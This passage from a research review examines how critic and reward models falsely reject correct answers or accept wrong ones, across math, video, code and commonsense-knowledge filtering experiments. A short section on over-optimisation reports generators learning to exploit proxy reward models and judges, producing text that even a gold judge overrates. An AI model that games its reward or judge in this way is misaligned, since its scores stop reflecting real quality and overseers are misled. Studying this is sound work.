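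Critics also make many of the same mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. In Iyengar's figures, taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, which eliminated about a third of the false rejections. But it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional increase, so the ratio of recall to false acceptance rate fell. Measured accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same procedure reduced both kinds of error and raised accuracy.

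The theoretical ceilings and limits also assume unlimited sampling. With a critic that passes 3% of drafts, the user waits for about 33 drafts on average before one is accepted. Any cap on the number of drafts turns some of that delay into failures, as it did for the software agent with its single attempt. A user who needs an answer from the first four candidates may therefore get none because of false rejections.

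The last assumption is that each output has one correct label. Dorner and colleagues assume a function that marks every answer as right or wrong, and Mukherjee and colleagues assume a fixed set of correct responses for each prompt. When readers disagree, as they may about the dog notes, the error rates depend on whose judgment counts as correct.

Suppose that 20% of the generator's notes are warm, 10% are blunt but civil, and 70% are bad by anyone's standard. The critic passes every warm note, no blunt ones, and a tenth of the bad ones. The false rejection rate is zero for a reader who approves only of warm notes and one third for a reader who approves of both warm and blunt ones. The ceiling is 0.74 for both readers, because they agree about every note that passes. A third reader finds the warm notes insincere and approves only of blunt ones. For that reader the critic rejects every good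 note, so the ceiling is zero and drawing more samples never helps.

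## Experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers can check answers in mathematics, programming and questions about video. They can therefore mark every candidate in a list as right or wrong, let a critic choose one, and compare its success rate with that of oracle selection, which succeeds whenever the list holds a right answer. The difference between the two rates is the oracle gap. Dividing it by the oracle's success rate gives the share of usable lists that the critic wasted:

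$$\text{wasted share} = \frac{\text{oracle success} - \text{critic's success}}{\text{oracle success}}$$

In a wasted list, the critic ranked every right answer below a wrong one.

### Right answers left in the list

In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes video as input, for five answers to each of 400 questions about videos. Four other general-purpose models, none specially trained as critics, then scored the answers.

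| Method of choosing | Right answers | Wasted share |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no reranking | 44.0% | 39% |
| Molmo2-8B | 46.5% | 36% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 47.8–48.5% | 33–34% |
| GLM-4.5V | 50.5–50.8% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.3–53.5% | 26% |
| Oracle selection | 72.3–72.5% | 0% |

The ranges allow for a few answers whose correctness was unclear. A system that always sent the first answer would waste 39% of the usable lists, so the best judge removed only a third of that waste, and InternVL removed about 15%.

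Weng and Huang built two tests from questions such as what state some jars are in when a phone first appears. The true answer is that the jars are partly hidden. The first test pairs this answer with a claim that the phone never appears, and the second pairs it with a claim that the jars are fully visible. Among models that gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning, InternVL did best on the first test and Qwen on the second, so a developer could easily have picked the wrong model.

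InternVL scored 86.5% on the first test and 74.6% with the video removed, so it could answer most of the test without the video. The generator also rarely makes the kind of mistake used in that test. Of 100 wrong answers labelled by hand, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event. A judge's accuracy on a test set is a poor predictor of how many right answers it will reject, unless the wrong answers in the test resemble the generator's.

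Asking for written reasoning before the verdict helped in some tests and hurt in others. It greatly improved three of the four models on artificial videos in which every event was visible. On natural video, it lowered accuracy on the first test by about 23 percentage points for both Qwen and InternVL. In 396 of its 440 wrong verdicts on this test, Qwen wrote that the event had never happened. It had missed something in the video and so rejected a true statement.

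*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with much stronger generators, again using a general-purpose model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as the judge. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. Its average success rate was 83.1%, the judge's selections raised this to 86.5%, and the oracle scored 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the judge chose among three attempts, one from each of three models. The models averaged 76.1%, the judge's selections reached 78.2%, and the oracle scored 84.4%.

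The judge wasted 6% of the usable lists on the first benchmark and 7% on the second, while choosing at random would have wasted about 10% on each, because most of the attempts were right. The judge captured 38% and 25% of the possible gain, close to the third that the best video judge captured. A small wasted share can therefore be due more to a strong generator than to a good judge.

Some of the loss comes from coarse scores. A judge that gave whole-number scores produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Kwok and colleagues averaged over all the scores the judge might give, weighting each by its probability. For one pair of attempts at a database task, a judge using a five-point scale tied 88 times out of 100 and favoured the correct attempt the other 12 times. With averaging and a 20-point scale, it favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. This was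 better than breaking the ties at random, which would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times, but it turned some ties into false rejections.

### Pruning unfinished solutions

A critic that scores unfinished work can do more damage, because its scores determine which right answers the generator gets to finish. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using beam search. At each step, the generator proposes eight continuations of every solution in progress, the critic ranks them all, and the search keeps only the top $b$. With $b = 4$, it keeps 4 of 32 candidates at every step and ends with 4 finished solutions.

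Yu and colleagues compared this with plain repeated sampling, in which the generator writes $b$ solutions independently without a critic. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. Coverage assumes an oracle selects the final solution, so any shortfall comes from the search itself. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, with problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They tested an outcome critic, which estimated the chance that an unfinished solution would end in the right answer, and a process critic, which judged whether each step was correct.

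With a single finished solution, search did better than plain sampling, and on GSM8K with the process critic it led by over 20 points. That lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. On MATH with the outcome critic, plain sampling overtook search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it generated eight candidates per step for every solution it kept.

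The next table shows how many percentage points search gained over plain sampling on MATH, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. For the last column, Yu and colleagues trained the models only on problems from levels 1 to 4.

| Critic and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome critic, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome critic, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
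| Process critic, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process critic, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, the losses are much larger on hard problems than on easy ones, although hard problems are the main reason to use search.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the outcome critic. They had the generator complete each candidate several times, and counted a candidate as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the critic discarded every valid candidate at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step.

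On MATH, a candidate counted as valid if just one of 16 completions succeeded, so some of the discarded candidates had little chance of success. Still, a bigger pool of candidates did not solve the problem. As Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates at the first step to 256, oracle selection found a valid one for more problems, but the critic's selections improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse.

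They tried two remedies, both of which reduce the critic's influence. The first turns the critic's scores into probabilities and randomly samples which candidates to keep, so high-scoring candidates are more likely to be kept but low-scoring ones still can be. This raised the success rate of individual selection steps by 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH, and 5.3 to 11.8 on difficulty levels absent from training. The most random setting did better than the least random one except on GSM8K.

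The second remedy completes each candidate once and has the same critic score the finished solution. Using only this new score gained 1.7 to 6.0 points, but giving it equal weight with the original score lost 0.8 points on MATH. The critic was apparently better at judging finished solutions than unfinished ones. Yu and colleagues measured both remedies at individual steps, so it is still unknown how many more problems a full search would solve. Unlike Rohatgi and colleagues' backtracking method, neither remedy lets the search return to an earlier point.

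### Correct work marked as wrong

The oracle gap doesn't include false rejections when the critic selects another right answer. False rejection rates include all of them, and they vary widely between critics. Agrawal and colleagues tabulated results for five models on PRMBench, which tests whether a critic can tell correct reasoning steps from wrong ones. The last column below divides recall by the false acceptance rate, the ratio that limits how well a pass-or-fail critic can perform.

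| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 2.0 |

GenPRM-7B rejects almost half of all correct steps, yet its ratio is as good as any in the table. If one failed step ends the attempt and the errors are independent, a flawless ten-step solution passes 62% of the time with Qwen-PRM-7B and 0.15% of the time with GenPRM-7B. A system that averages the step scores would reject fewer flawless solutions.

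Critics of whole answers can be strict too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejects 39.2% of correct answers. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) used this model in an experiment in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They treat a critic's verdict as the true verdict with random errors added, where the probability of an error depends on whether the answer is correct. They estimate both error probabilities from data and correct for the errors when they use the critic to train a generator.

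The 39.2% is an estimate of the first probability, averaged over one set of problems. It depends on how the reward model's score is converted into a verdict. The method treats all correct answers to a prompt alike, so it can't show whether the critic mostly rejects answers written in a particular way.

*Checking the Checkers* reports a more uneven pattern from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which a verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues had 15 general-purpose models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning. The same models then judged the answers without an answer key, writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the problem's difficulty was measured by the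 average success rate of all 15 models.

The models recognised correct answers less often as problems got harder, in every subject and model family. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong answers. They caught fewer wrong answers when the generator was stronger, because its mistakes are harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the share caught fell from 68% to 17%.

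To explain the false rejections, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the judging model had made mistakes when solving the problem itself. A model that works out a wrong answer is likely to reject a right one, and this will happen more often on hard problems. But some of the rejections may be fair, because Zhou and colleagues counted any response with the right final answer as correct, and many of the problems were multiple choice. On hard questions, more of the right answers are lucky guesses with poor reasoning.

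An overall rejection rate can hide this pattern. Suppose a generator answers 95% of the easiest questions and 10% of the hardest correctly, with equal numbers of each. A critic with the two rejection rates above would reject only about 5% of all correct answers, because about 90% of those are answers to easy questions.

People would hardly notice the critic's mistakes on easy questions. But if only one draft in ten is correct on a hard question, and the critic rejects half of the correct ones, it takes about 20 drafts on average to get a correct one accepted, instead of 10. If the critic also accepts 30% of wrong drafts, accuracy on hard questions is at most 16%, however many drafts are sampled, compared with 27% if it accepted every correct draft. The critic would then be least useful on hard questions, which people are also least able to check for themselves.

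### Training a critic to pass fewer wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to fix the opposite fault, the tendency of critics such as Qwen-PRM-7B to accept wrong steps. They partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of labelled solutions, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. A critic trained with cross-entropy on mostly correct steps becomes too likely to label a step correct.

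Their method, PRISM, trains the critic on pairs of steps that continue the same unfinished solution, one correct and one wrong. The critic learns to rank the correct step higher through a Bradley–Terry loss. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and labelled them as wrong next steps. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a wrong next step if the simplification hasn't happened yet. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs. They dropped the pairs that were hardest for the critic and trained on the remaining 132,000 or so, from easy to hard.

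With PRISM, the share of wrong steps passed on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio of recall to false acceptance rate still rose from 1.4 to 1.9, so this was a good trade by the formula for the ceiling. PRISM also balanced the two errors better across different thresholds, so it ranks steps better and isn't merely stricter. The gain was less clear on ProcessBench, where the critic must find the first mistake in a solution. The combined score for correct and incorrect solutions hardly changed on the two easier problem sets and fell by one or two points on the two harder ones.

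The extra pairs may explain some of the new false rejections. The critic learns from them that a true statement is wrong if it comes too early, but a capable solver may skip steps and still be right. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They report best-of-N improvements of up to 33% on mathematics and programming problems, with especially large gains when the generator came from a different model family than the critic. However, they added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the largest total, rather than returning the highest-scoring solution. This gives some protection against false rejections. Three correct solutions that score 0.4 each will beat a wrong one that scores 0.9, which would win under ordinary best-of-N. The results show that PRISM helps with this kind of voting, but they don't test the theorem's claim that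 when the top candidate wins, false rejections only cause delay.

### Sharing attempts among many problems

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in another setting, where many problems share a budget of attempts. A problem leaves the pool once a checker accepts an answer to it. The simplest policy, round-robin, gives each remaining problem one attempt in turn. Bae's alternative uses a related model's past results to estimate which problems are solvable, and concentrates the attempts on those. With a perfect checker and a budget of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of MATH problems solved by the weak model Pythia-1.4B from 14% to 27%.

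Bae then added random errors to the checker. The table shows the lead over round-robin in percentage points, from a separate set of simulations.

| Problems and generator | No errors | 20% false rejections | 2% false acceptances | 5% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 11.1 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
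| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The informed policy keeps its lead over round-robin at a false rejection rate of 20%, but loses almost all of it at a false acceptance rate of 5%. Many of these problems are hopeless for the generator, and at that false acceptance rate, each hopeless problem has a 56% chance of leaving the pool with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. The informed policy loses its advantage because round-robin then stops spending attempts on those problems too.

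The table is limited evidence that false rejections are harmless. It compares two policies that use the same faulty checker, so false rejections could reduce the number of problems solved under both without changing one policy's lead over the other. The simulated errors were also random, so each correct attempt had a new 80% chance of acceptance. A critic that always rejects a certain style of proof would reject every correct attempt in that style.

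A 20% false rejection rate is also far lower than real critics achieve when they can accept only a few wrong answers. Bae tested three reward models on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time. With the threshold set to accept 1% of wrong answers, the reward models rejected 85% to 98% of the correct ones.

On the hard MATH problems, with two attempts each, round-robin solved 25.6% with a perfect checker but only 3.5% with the best of these reward models. A looser threshold, which accepted 5% of wrong answers, raised this to 12.6%, but the system then accepted wrong answers to 7.2% of the problems. On hard GPQA questions, round-robin solved 23.3% with a perfect checker, while no policy with a reward model solved more than about 1%. A developer who follows the advice to cut false acceptances first may therefore get a critic that rejects almost everything.

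### When another model stands in for the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton adapted this kind of experiment for text that has no answer key. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimised text for the proxy's score, through best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

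This effect is called over-optimisation. In best-of-N, once there are enough candidates, the proxy increasingly picks the winner because of its own scoring mistakes and rejects candidates that the gold model scores higher. Later work with answer keys has found a similar pattern. *Tail Competition*, for example, reported that accuracy rose and then fell with some real reward models.

The gold model can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a 2026 experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained generators against language-model judges and evaluated the results with a separate gold judge. When the training judges could reason, the generators learned to write text that the gold judge also overrated, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The opposite error is harder to detect in this design. If the gold model underrates a kind of good writing, the experiment counts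 that writing as bad, and a proxy that rejects it appears accurate.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

Two correct solutions to a maths problem are usually interchangeable, so a user who receives one loses nothing if the critic rejects the other. The oracle gap relies on this interchangeability. A critic of dog notes could reject every joke and still have an oracle gap of zero, as long as it always ranked a polite note like draft A first.

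To detect such a loss, researchers would have to label all the acceptable drafts and calculate recall separately for jokes, blunt notes and any other kind they care about. They also couldn't use some of the protections available in mathematics. For example, Agrawal and colleagues' voting method needs several solutions with the same final answer, but no two notes share a final answer.

Another difficulty is that the labels can depend on who assigns them. In Weng and Huang's video study, two annotators independently checked the statements and agreed on 98.2% of them. Readers who disagree about which dog notes are fit to send have different oracles, so the same critic can have a gap of zero for one reader but not for another.

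## Human audits of filtered collections of everyday knowledge

When text has no answer key, people have to label it. This is easiest for everyday knowledge, because most readers can judge in seconds whether "X starts running, so X gets in shape" is reasonable. Researchers have used critics to filter millions of such statements, and a few published enough ratings to estimate how many good ones the critics rejected.

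### Six million if-then statements

The most useful case is *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, in which West and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on the statements that passed their critic. Their statements follow the format of ATOMIC, a collection that people wrote by hand. Each one links an event to an inference through one of seven relations, such as what the person needed beforehand, what they want afterwards, or what might get in the way.

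West and colleagues showed the large model, GPT-3, ten events at a time, drawn at random from 100 good human-written ones, and had it continue the list until they had 165,000 different events. A smaller, cheaper version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each combination of event and relation. That makes about 11.5 million statements, of which 6.46 million remained after the team removed duplicates and fragments. They put the cost at about $6,000, versus $40,000 for the 600,000 comparable statements in ATOMIC. Researchers have since adapted the method to other collections, including one of moral judgments.

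Three crowdworkers judged each of 3,000 statements as always or often true, sometimes or likely true, far-fetched or never true, or invalid, with the option to decline. The first two ratings counted as acceptable. The raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's statements and 86.8% of a sample of 1,000 human-written ones. The critic, trained on a separate round of judgments, then scored the whole collection, and the team tried four cutoffs.

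### What the cutoffs threw away

West and colleagues report the size and acceptance rate of each collection. The last three columns below are estimates calculated from those rounded figures.

| Statements kept | Acceptable | Good statements lost | Bad statements removed | Acceptable share of discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.46M (no filter) | 78.5% | – | – | – |
| 5.1M | 88.4% | 11% | 60% | 41% |
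| 4.4M | 91.5% | 21% | 75% | 51% |
| 3.0M | 95.3% | 44% | 91% | 64% |
| 2.5M | 96.4% | 52% | 94% | 67% |

Before filtering, 78.5% of the 6.46 million statements were acceptable, or about 5.07 million. The strictest cutoff kept 2.5 million statements, of which 96.4%, or 2.41 million, were acceptable. It therefore discarded about 2.66 million acceptable statements, roughly two thirds of the 3.96 million it removed. The mildest cutoff removed 1.36 million statements, of which about 0.56 million were acceptable.

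These estimates are fairly firm. About 1,840 of the 3,000 rated statements fell below the strictest cutoff, which gives a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. About 630 fell below the mildest cutoff, which gives an error of about 4 points, and the rounded sizes could shift that estimate by another 2 points.

The last cut, from 3.0 million statements to 2.5 million, removed half a million statements, about 90% of which were acceptable. That rate is at least as high as the human-written collection's. The team was discarding about nine acceptable statements for every unacceptable one to raise the acceptance rate by 1.1 points.

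The amount of good text a filter discards also depends on the source of the text. In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues collected 2,000 judgments for each of four sources, including ATOMIC, and trained a critic for each. The table shows the results when each critic keeps the half of its source that it scores higher. The last column is again an estimate. Each half contains only about 150 rated statements, so its figures could be off by up to 8 points.

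| Source | Acceptable overall | Acceptable in kept half | Acceptable in discarded half |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ATOMIC) | 84.0% | 88.7% | 79% |
| GPT-3 | 79.3% | 90.7% | 68% |
| GPT-J | 71.7% | 88.0% | 55% |
| T5-11B | 64.7% | 84.7% | 45% |

The critic for the weakest generator separated the halves by 40 points, but the critic for human-written statements separated them by only 9. If a developer switches to a better generator and keeps discarding the same share of its text, most of the discarded text will therefore be good, and the remaining mistakes may also be harder for the critic to detect.

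### What the critic learned to detect

West and colleagues describe two kinds of rejected statement. Some are illogical pairings, such as "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". In others, one half of the statement makes little sense by itself, as in "X has a fire in the bath".

Comparing the critic with versions given less information shows how much it relied on spotting odd phrases and how much on checking the logic between event and inference. Ranking statements at random scored 79.3 on average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds. A critic given only the inference scored 81.9, and one given only the event scored 86.2. Combining the two halves without considering how they fit together gave 87.1, and the full critic reached 94.0. So about half of the critic's advantage over chance came from spotting odd phrases, and the other half from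 checking the logic.

The strong result for events alone suggests that an event that lowers the critic's score is likely to do so for every inference attached to it, including good ones. For example, "X has a fire in the bath, so X calls the fire brigade" is sound reasoning about an unlikely event. The ablation doesn't show whether this happened often, because it measures what helps the critic rank correctly, not which good statements it ranks low. But the two kinds of fault can't explain most of what the strictest cutoff removed, since raters found two thirds of it acceptable.

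Another possibility is that the good statements the critic rejected were mostly true "sometimes", while the ones it kept were mostly true "always". Annotators are more likely to disagree about a statement that holds only sometimes, so a critic trained on single annotators' verdicts would give it a middling score. The published acceptance rates combine the two grades, so this can't be confirmed from them.

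### What the filtering bought

The small model benefited from filtering. West and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which is about a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, on three versions of the collection. They asked each student model for inferences about human-written events and had people rate 1,000 of the answers. The student trained on unfiltered text gave acceptable answers 78.4% of the time. Training on the 4.4-million collection raised this to 82.9%, and training on the 2.5-million collection raised it to 87.5%. GPT-3 scored 73.3%, and a student trained on ATOMIC scored 81.5%.

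The best student model was thus trained on fewer than half of the good statements available. Leaving out the rest did not visibly hurt its performance on this test, but the test requires one answer per input, so a model that never learned the less obvious inferences could still do well by giving a safe one each time.

West and colleagues' check on variety needs similarly careful interpretation. They removed any inference whose wording overlapped too much with others for the same event and relation. This left 68% of the unfiltered collection and 80% of the collection filtered at the strictest cutoff. They conjecture that GPT-3 defaults to common sentence patterns when it writes something inconsistent, so a critic could recognise those patterns and improve both quality and variety by removing them. They say this needs further study.

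Some or all of the rise could come from deletion itself, since removing inferences reduces near-copies even if the choice is random. Suppose two of ten inferences about an event are near-copies. If a filter deletes five of the ten at random, both copies survive only 22% of the time. A comparison with random deletion would show how much of the rise is due to the critic. In absolute terms, the number of distinct statements fell from 4.38 million to 2.00 million. The measure compares inferences only within the same event, so it wouldn't reflect the loss of whole events.

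Such losses are likely, since the critic can reject every candidate for some inputs. After deduplication, each combination of event and relation had an average of 5.6 inferences, and the strictest cutoff kept 39% of all statements. Random rejection at that rate would have left about 6% of the combinations with no inferences. The real share is probably higher, because anything about an event that lowers the critic's scores affects all its inferences at once.

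At the paper's estimate of about a tenth of a cent per statement, the 2.66 million lost statements cost around $2,500 to generate. Replacing them would be cheap unless the critic's errors are systematic.

### Retraining the generator on what passes

In *I2D2*, Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 XL to write about 16 million generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds can fly". A critic trained on about 12,000 labelled statements discarded most of the candidates. The team retrained the generator on those that passed, then repeated the cycle. The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45% to 58% and then to 62%.

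A high discard rate is not evidence of false rejection here, since a perfect critic would also have discarded 55% of the first round. But retraining the generator makes false rejections harder to find. If the critic gives low scores to some kind of true statement, the retrained generator will write fewer statements of that kind, so fewer will appear in the next round's discards and the critic will seem to make fewer mistakes.

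Generics are easy to misjudge. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true, although most mosquitoes don't. When Bhagavatula and colleagues asked crowdworkers to sort generics into types, examples like this one were too hard for non-experts. The researchers also instructed people judging truth to answer "don't know" to anything they would have to look up, even if it was correct, and gave the example that a flea can accelerate faster than the Space Shuttle. A critic trained on these labels therefore gets few examples of unfamiliar truths marked as true. The researchers acknowledge that their critic can be noisy, and that the statements it keeps mostly represent what is true in North America, where their annotators lived.

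They did check for variety, using a method ecologists use to count animals. They drew two large random samples and counted how many statements in the second resembled one in the first. Fewer repeats imply more distinct statements in the whole collection. By this estimate, their collection had at least three times as many distinct statements per concept as GenericsKB, an earlier collection extracted from existing texts. This comparison with someone else's collection doesn't show what their own critic removed.

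### A threshold of 0.99 that keeps half

A filter's threshold is a poor guide to its strictness. In *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) trained a critic on 20,000 single judgments and kept only statements that it rated at least 99% likely to be plausible. More than half of the collection passed, which they took as a sign that the newer GPT models used to generate it had produced good statements.

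The critic may also have been overconfident, since 99% confidence is hard to justify for verdicts on which people often disagree. When three people rated the same 200 statements, their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

This filter helped the student little. Across four tasks, it raised or lowered the student's scores by at most about 2 points, and with 100 examples per task, differences that small could easily be chance. The team also tried keeping every statement. They labeled each one with the critic's grade during training, then asked the student for answers that would be graded plausible. This student did slightly better than the filtered one on two tasks, the same on one and worse on the fourth. The method keeps good statements that the critic wrongly graded low, but the student still learns to associate them with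 a low grade.

### Strict filters and later rounds

*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) expanded ATOMIC in two steps. ChatGPT replaced part of each event with a broader concept, so that a bar became a "social gathering place". Llama 2 then made the concept concrete again, for example as a beer festival. Each step produced 6.18 million statements, and a separate critic filtered each set. Experts rated 3,000 statements per set, so subtraction again gives an estimate for the discards.

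| Threshold of 0.9 | Kept | Acceptable before and after | Good statements lost | Acceptable share of discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 2.14M | 82.6%, 97.2% | 59% | 75% |
| Concrete examples | 2.21M | 77.9%, 94.5% | 57% | 69% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced the number of discards but hardly reduced the share that were acceptable, which was still about 72% for concepts and 64% for examples. When West and colleagues' critic discarded a similar proportion of text, only 51% of the discards were acceptable. One difference is that their critic had been trained on labelled samples of the text it filtered, whereas Wang and colleagues used two existing critics.

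A borrowed critic can outperform a system's own. Vera, one of the two, is a general-purpose critic for everyday statements. According to *Vera* (2023), it beat I2D2's own critic by 2 points of area under the ROC curve on I2D2's labelled data. The I2D2 critic did not generalise well to other benchmarks.

At 0.9, the filter kept 35% of the concept statements but only 26% of the distinct concepts, which fell from 853,500 to 219,400. Deleting statements at random would have kept at least 35% of the distinct concepts, because a concept that appears in several statements survives if any one of them does. The critic therefore removed rare concepts more often than chance would. Some were surely rare because they were bad, but the ratings don't show how many. The pattern was reversed for the concrete examples, where 56% of the distinct ones survived.

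Wang and colleagues found that stricter thresholds helped the students on all three tasks they tested, and suspected that going above 0.9 might help further. They did not go higher because the method is meant to run in a loop, where each round starts from the examples that survived the last. If too few survive, the loop runs out of new material early. This is a prediction, since they built the collection in a single pass. In a small trial of a second round, 58% of the concepts and 44% of the examples were new.

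### Labelling a sample of the discards

Without ratings of the unfiltered text, researchers can draw a random sample from the discards and have people label it.

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) reports a human audit of the filtering behind a test of document search. A language model had checked facts taken from financial, legal and patent documents, and then checked questions built from those facts. Eight researchers judged 480 items, half of which the model had passed. They found 51 of the 120 rejected facts and 59 of the 120 rejected questions acceptable. Among the items that had passed, they found 8 faulty facts and 12 faulty questions. Cho and Lee defend the strict filtering by arguing that a flawed question damages a test more than a missing one does. That is reasonable for a test, which needs only enough good questions.

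Converting the acceptable share of the discards, $s$, into a false rejection rate requires two more figures: the share of all text that the filter discarded, $d$, and the precision of the text it kept, $P$. The formula is

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{d\,s}{d\,s + (1-d)\,P}$$

In Cho and Lee's sample, 42.5% of the facts the filter discarded were good ($s$ = 0.425), as were 93.3% of the facts it kept ($P$ = 0.933). If the filter discarded 20% of all facts, it wrongly rejected about 10% of the good ones. If it discarded 60%, it wrongly rejected about 41%. The sample doesn't show what share of all facts the filter discarded ($d$), because it contained equal numbers of passed and failed items by design.

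The uncertainty in $s$ depends on how many discards people label. With $n$ labels, the 95% interval is roughly

$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

It is widest when half of the discards are acceptable.

| Discards labelled | Interval if half are acceptable |
|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports a check of 50 items for a set of automatically filtered test sentences. A check that small can reveal a badly broken filter but little else. About 400 items is a sensible minimum for a usable estimate. Labelling 400 of the items discarded at West and colleagues' strictest cutoff would have put the false rejection rate between about 51% and 54%, if the precision is taken as known. At the rate they paid, three ratings per item would have cost at most about $200.

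A single overall sample contains too few examples of rare kinds of text to judge them reliably. If jokes make up 2% of the discards, a sample of 400 will contain about eight. Anyone who suspects that a critic scores jokes too low should sample them separately, then weight the results by how common each kind of text is. Sampling separately by critic score also helps, because discards just below the threshold are usually much better than those at the bottom. Raters should see discarded and accepted items mixed together, without the critic's verdicts, which could sway them.

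Raters' mistakes need a separate check, such as having several people label the same items. Suppose raters accept 10% of bad statements and reject 10% of good ones. If 10% of the discarded statements are good, raters will accept 18% of them, and labelling more statements won't correct this error.

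## Experiments in ranking and filtering moral text

A moral judgment usually requires more information than a judgment about everyday knowledge. It can depend on which rule applies, what the person wanted and what happened next. Researchers have still used the same kinds of critic to rank and filter moral text. As in the work on everyday knowledge, the people who checked the results looked mostly at the text the critic had chosen.

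### Seven-sentence stories

Emelin and colleagues had crowdworkers write 12,000 short stories for the Moral Stories dataset. Each worker picked one of three norms and wrote a seven-sentence story based on it, following a fixed plan. The table paraphrases one of the stories.

| Sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | People should be respectful of others at work |
| Situation | It is lunchtime in James's crowded open-plan office |
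| Intention | He wants to eat at his desk while he finishes a project |
| Moral action | He buys a salad |
| Moral consequence | Everyone gets their work done |
| Immoral action | He buys a curry |
| Immoral consequence | The smell annoys and distracts his co-workers |

Many people would see nothing wrong with the curry. The label "immoral" means only that one worker wrote the action as a violation of one norm. If a critic trained on such labels rejects a desk lunch that most readers would accept, the rejection is scored as correct against the dataset.

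The critic was RoBERTa-Large, the model West and colleagues used for everyday knowledge. It classified actions as moral or immoral, and Emelin and colleagues varied how much of the story it received. They also made the test harder. One version used norms unlike those in the training stories, and another used stories without the words that most often reveal the answer.

| Shown with the action | Accuracy, unfamiliar norms | Accuracy, no telltale words |
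|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Norm | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Norm, situation and intention | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The norm helps because an action can break one rule and keep another, and without the norm a critic has no basis for choosing which rule to apply. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of chatbot replies, a chatbot says that it smokes marijuana to relax and that this eases its anxiety. The reply conflicts with the rule that breaking the law is wrong but fits the rule that people should be free to use any treatment that works.

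The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because workers tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral actions unhappy ones. The critic could therefore tell whether an action was moral from whether its consequence was happy.

### Picking one action out of ten

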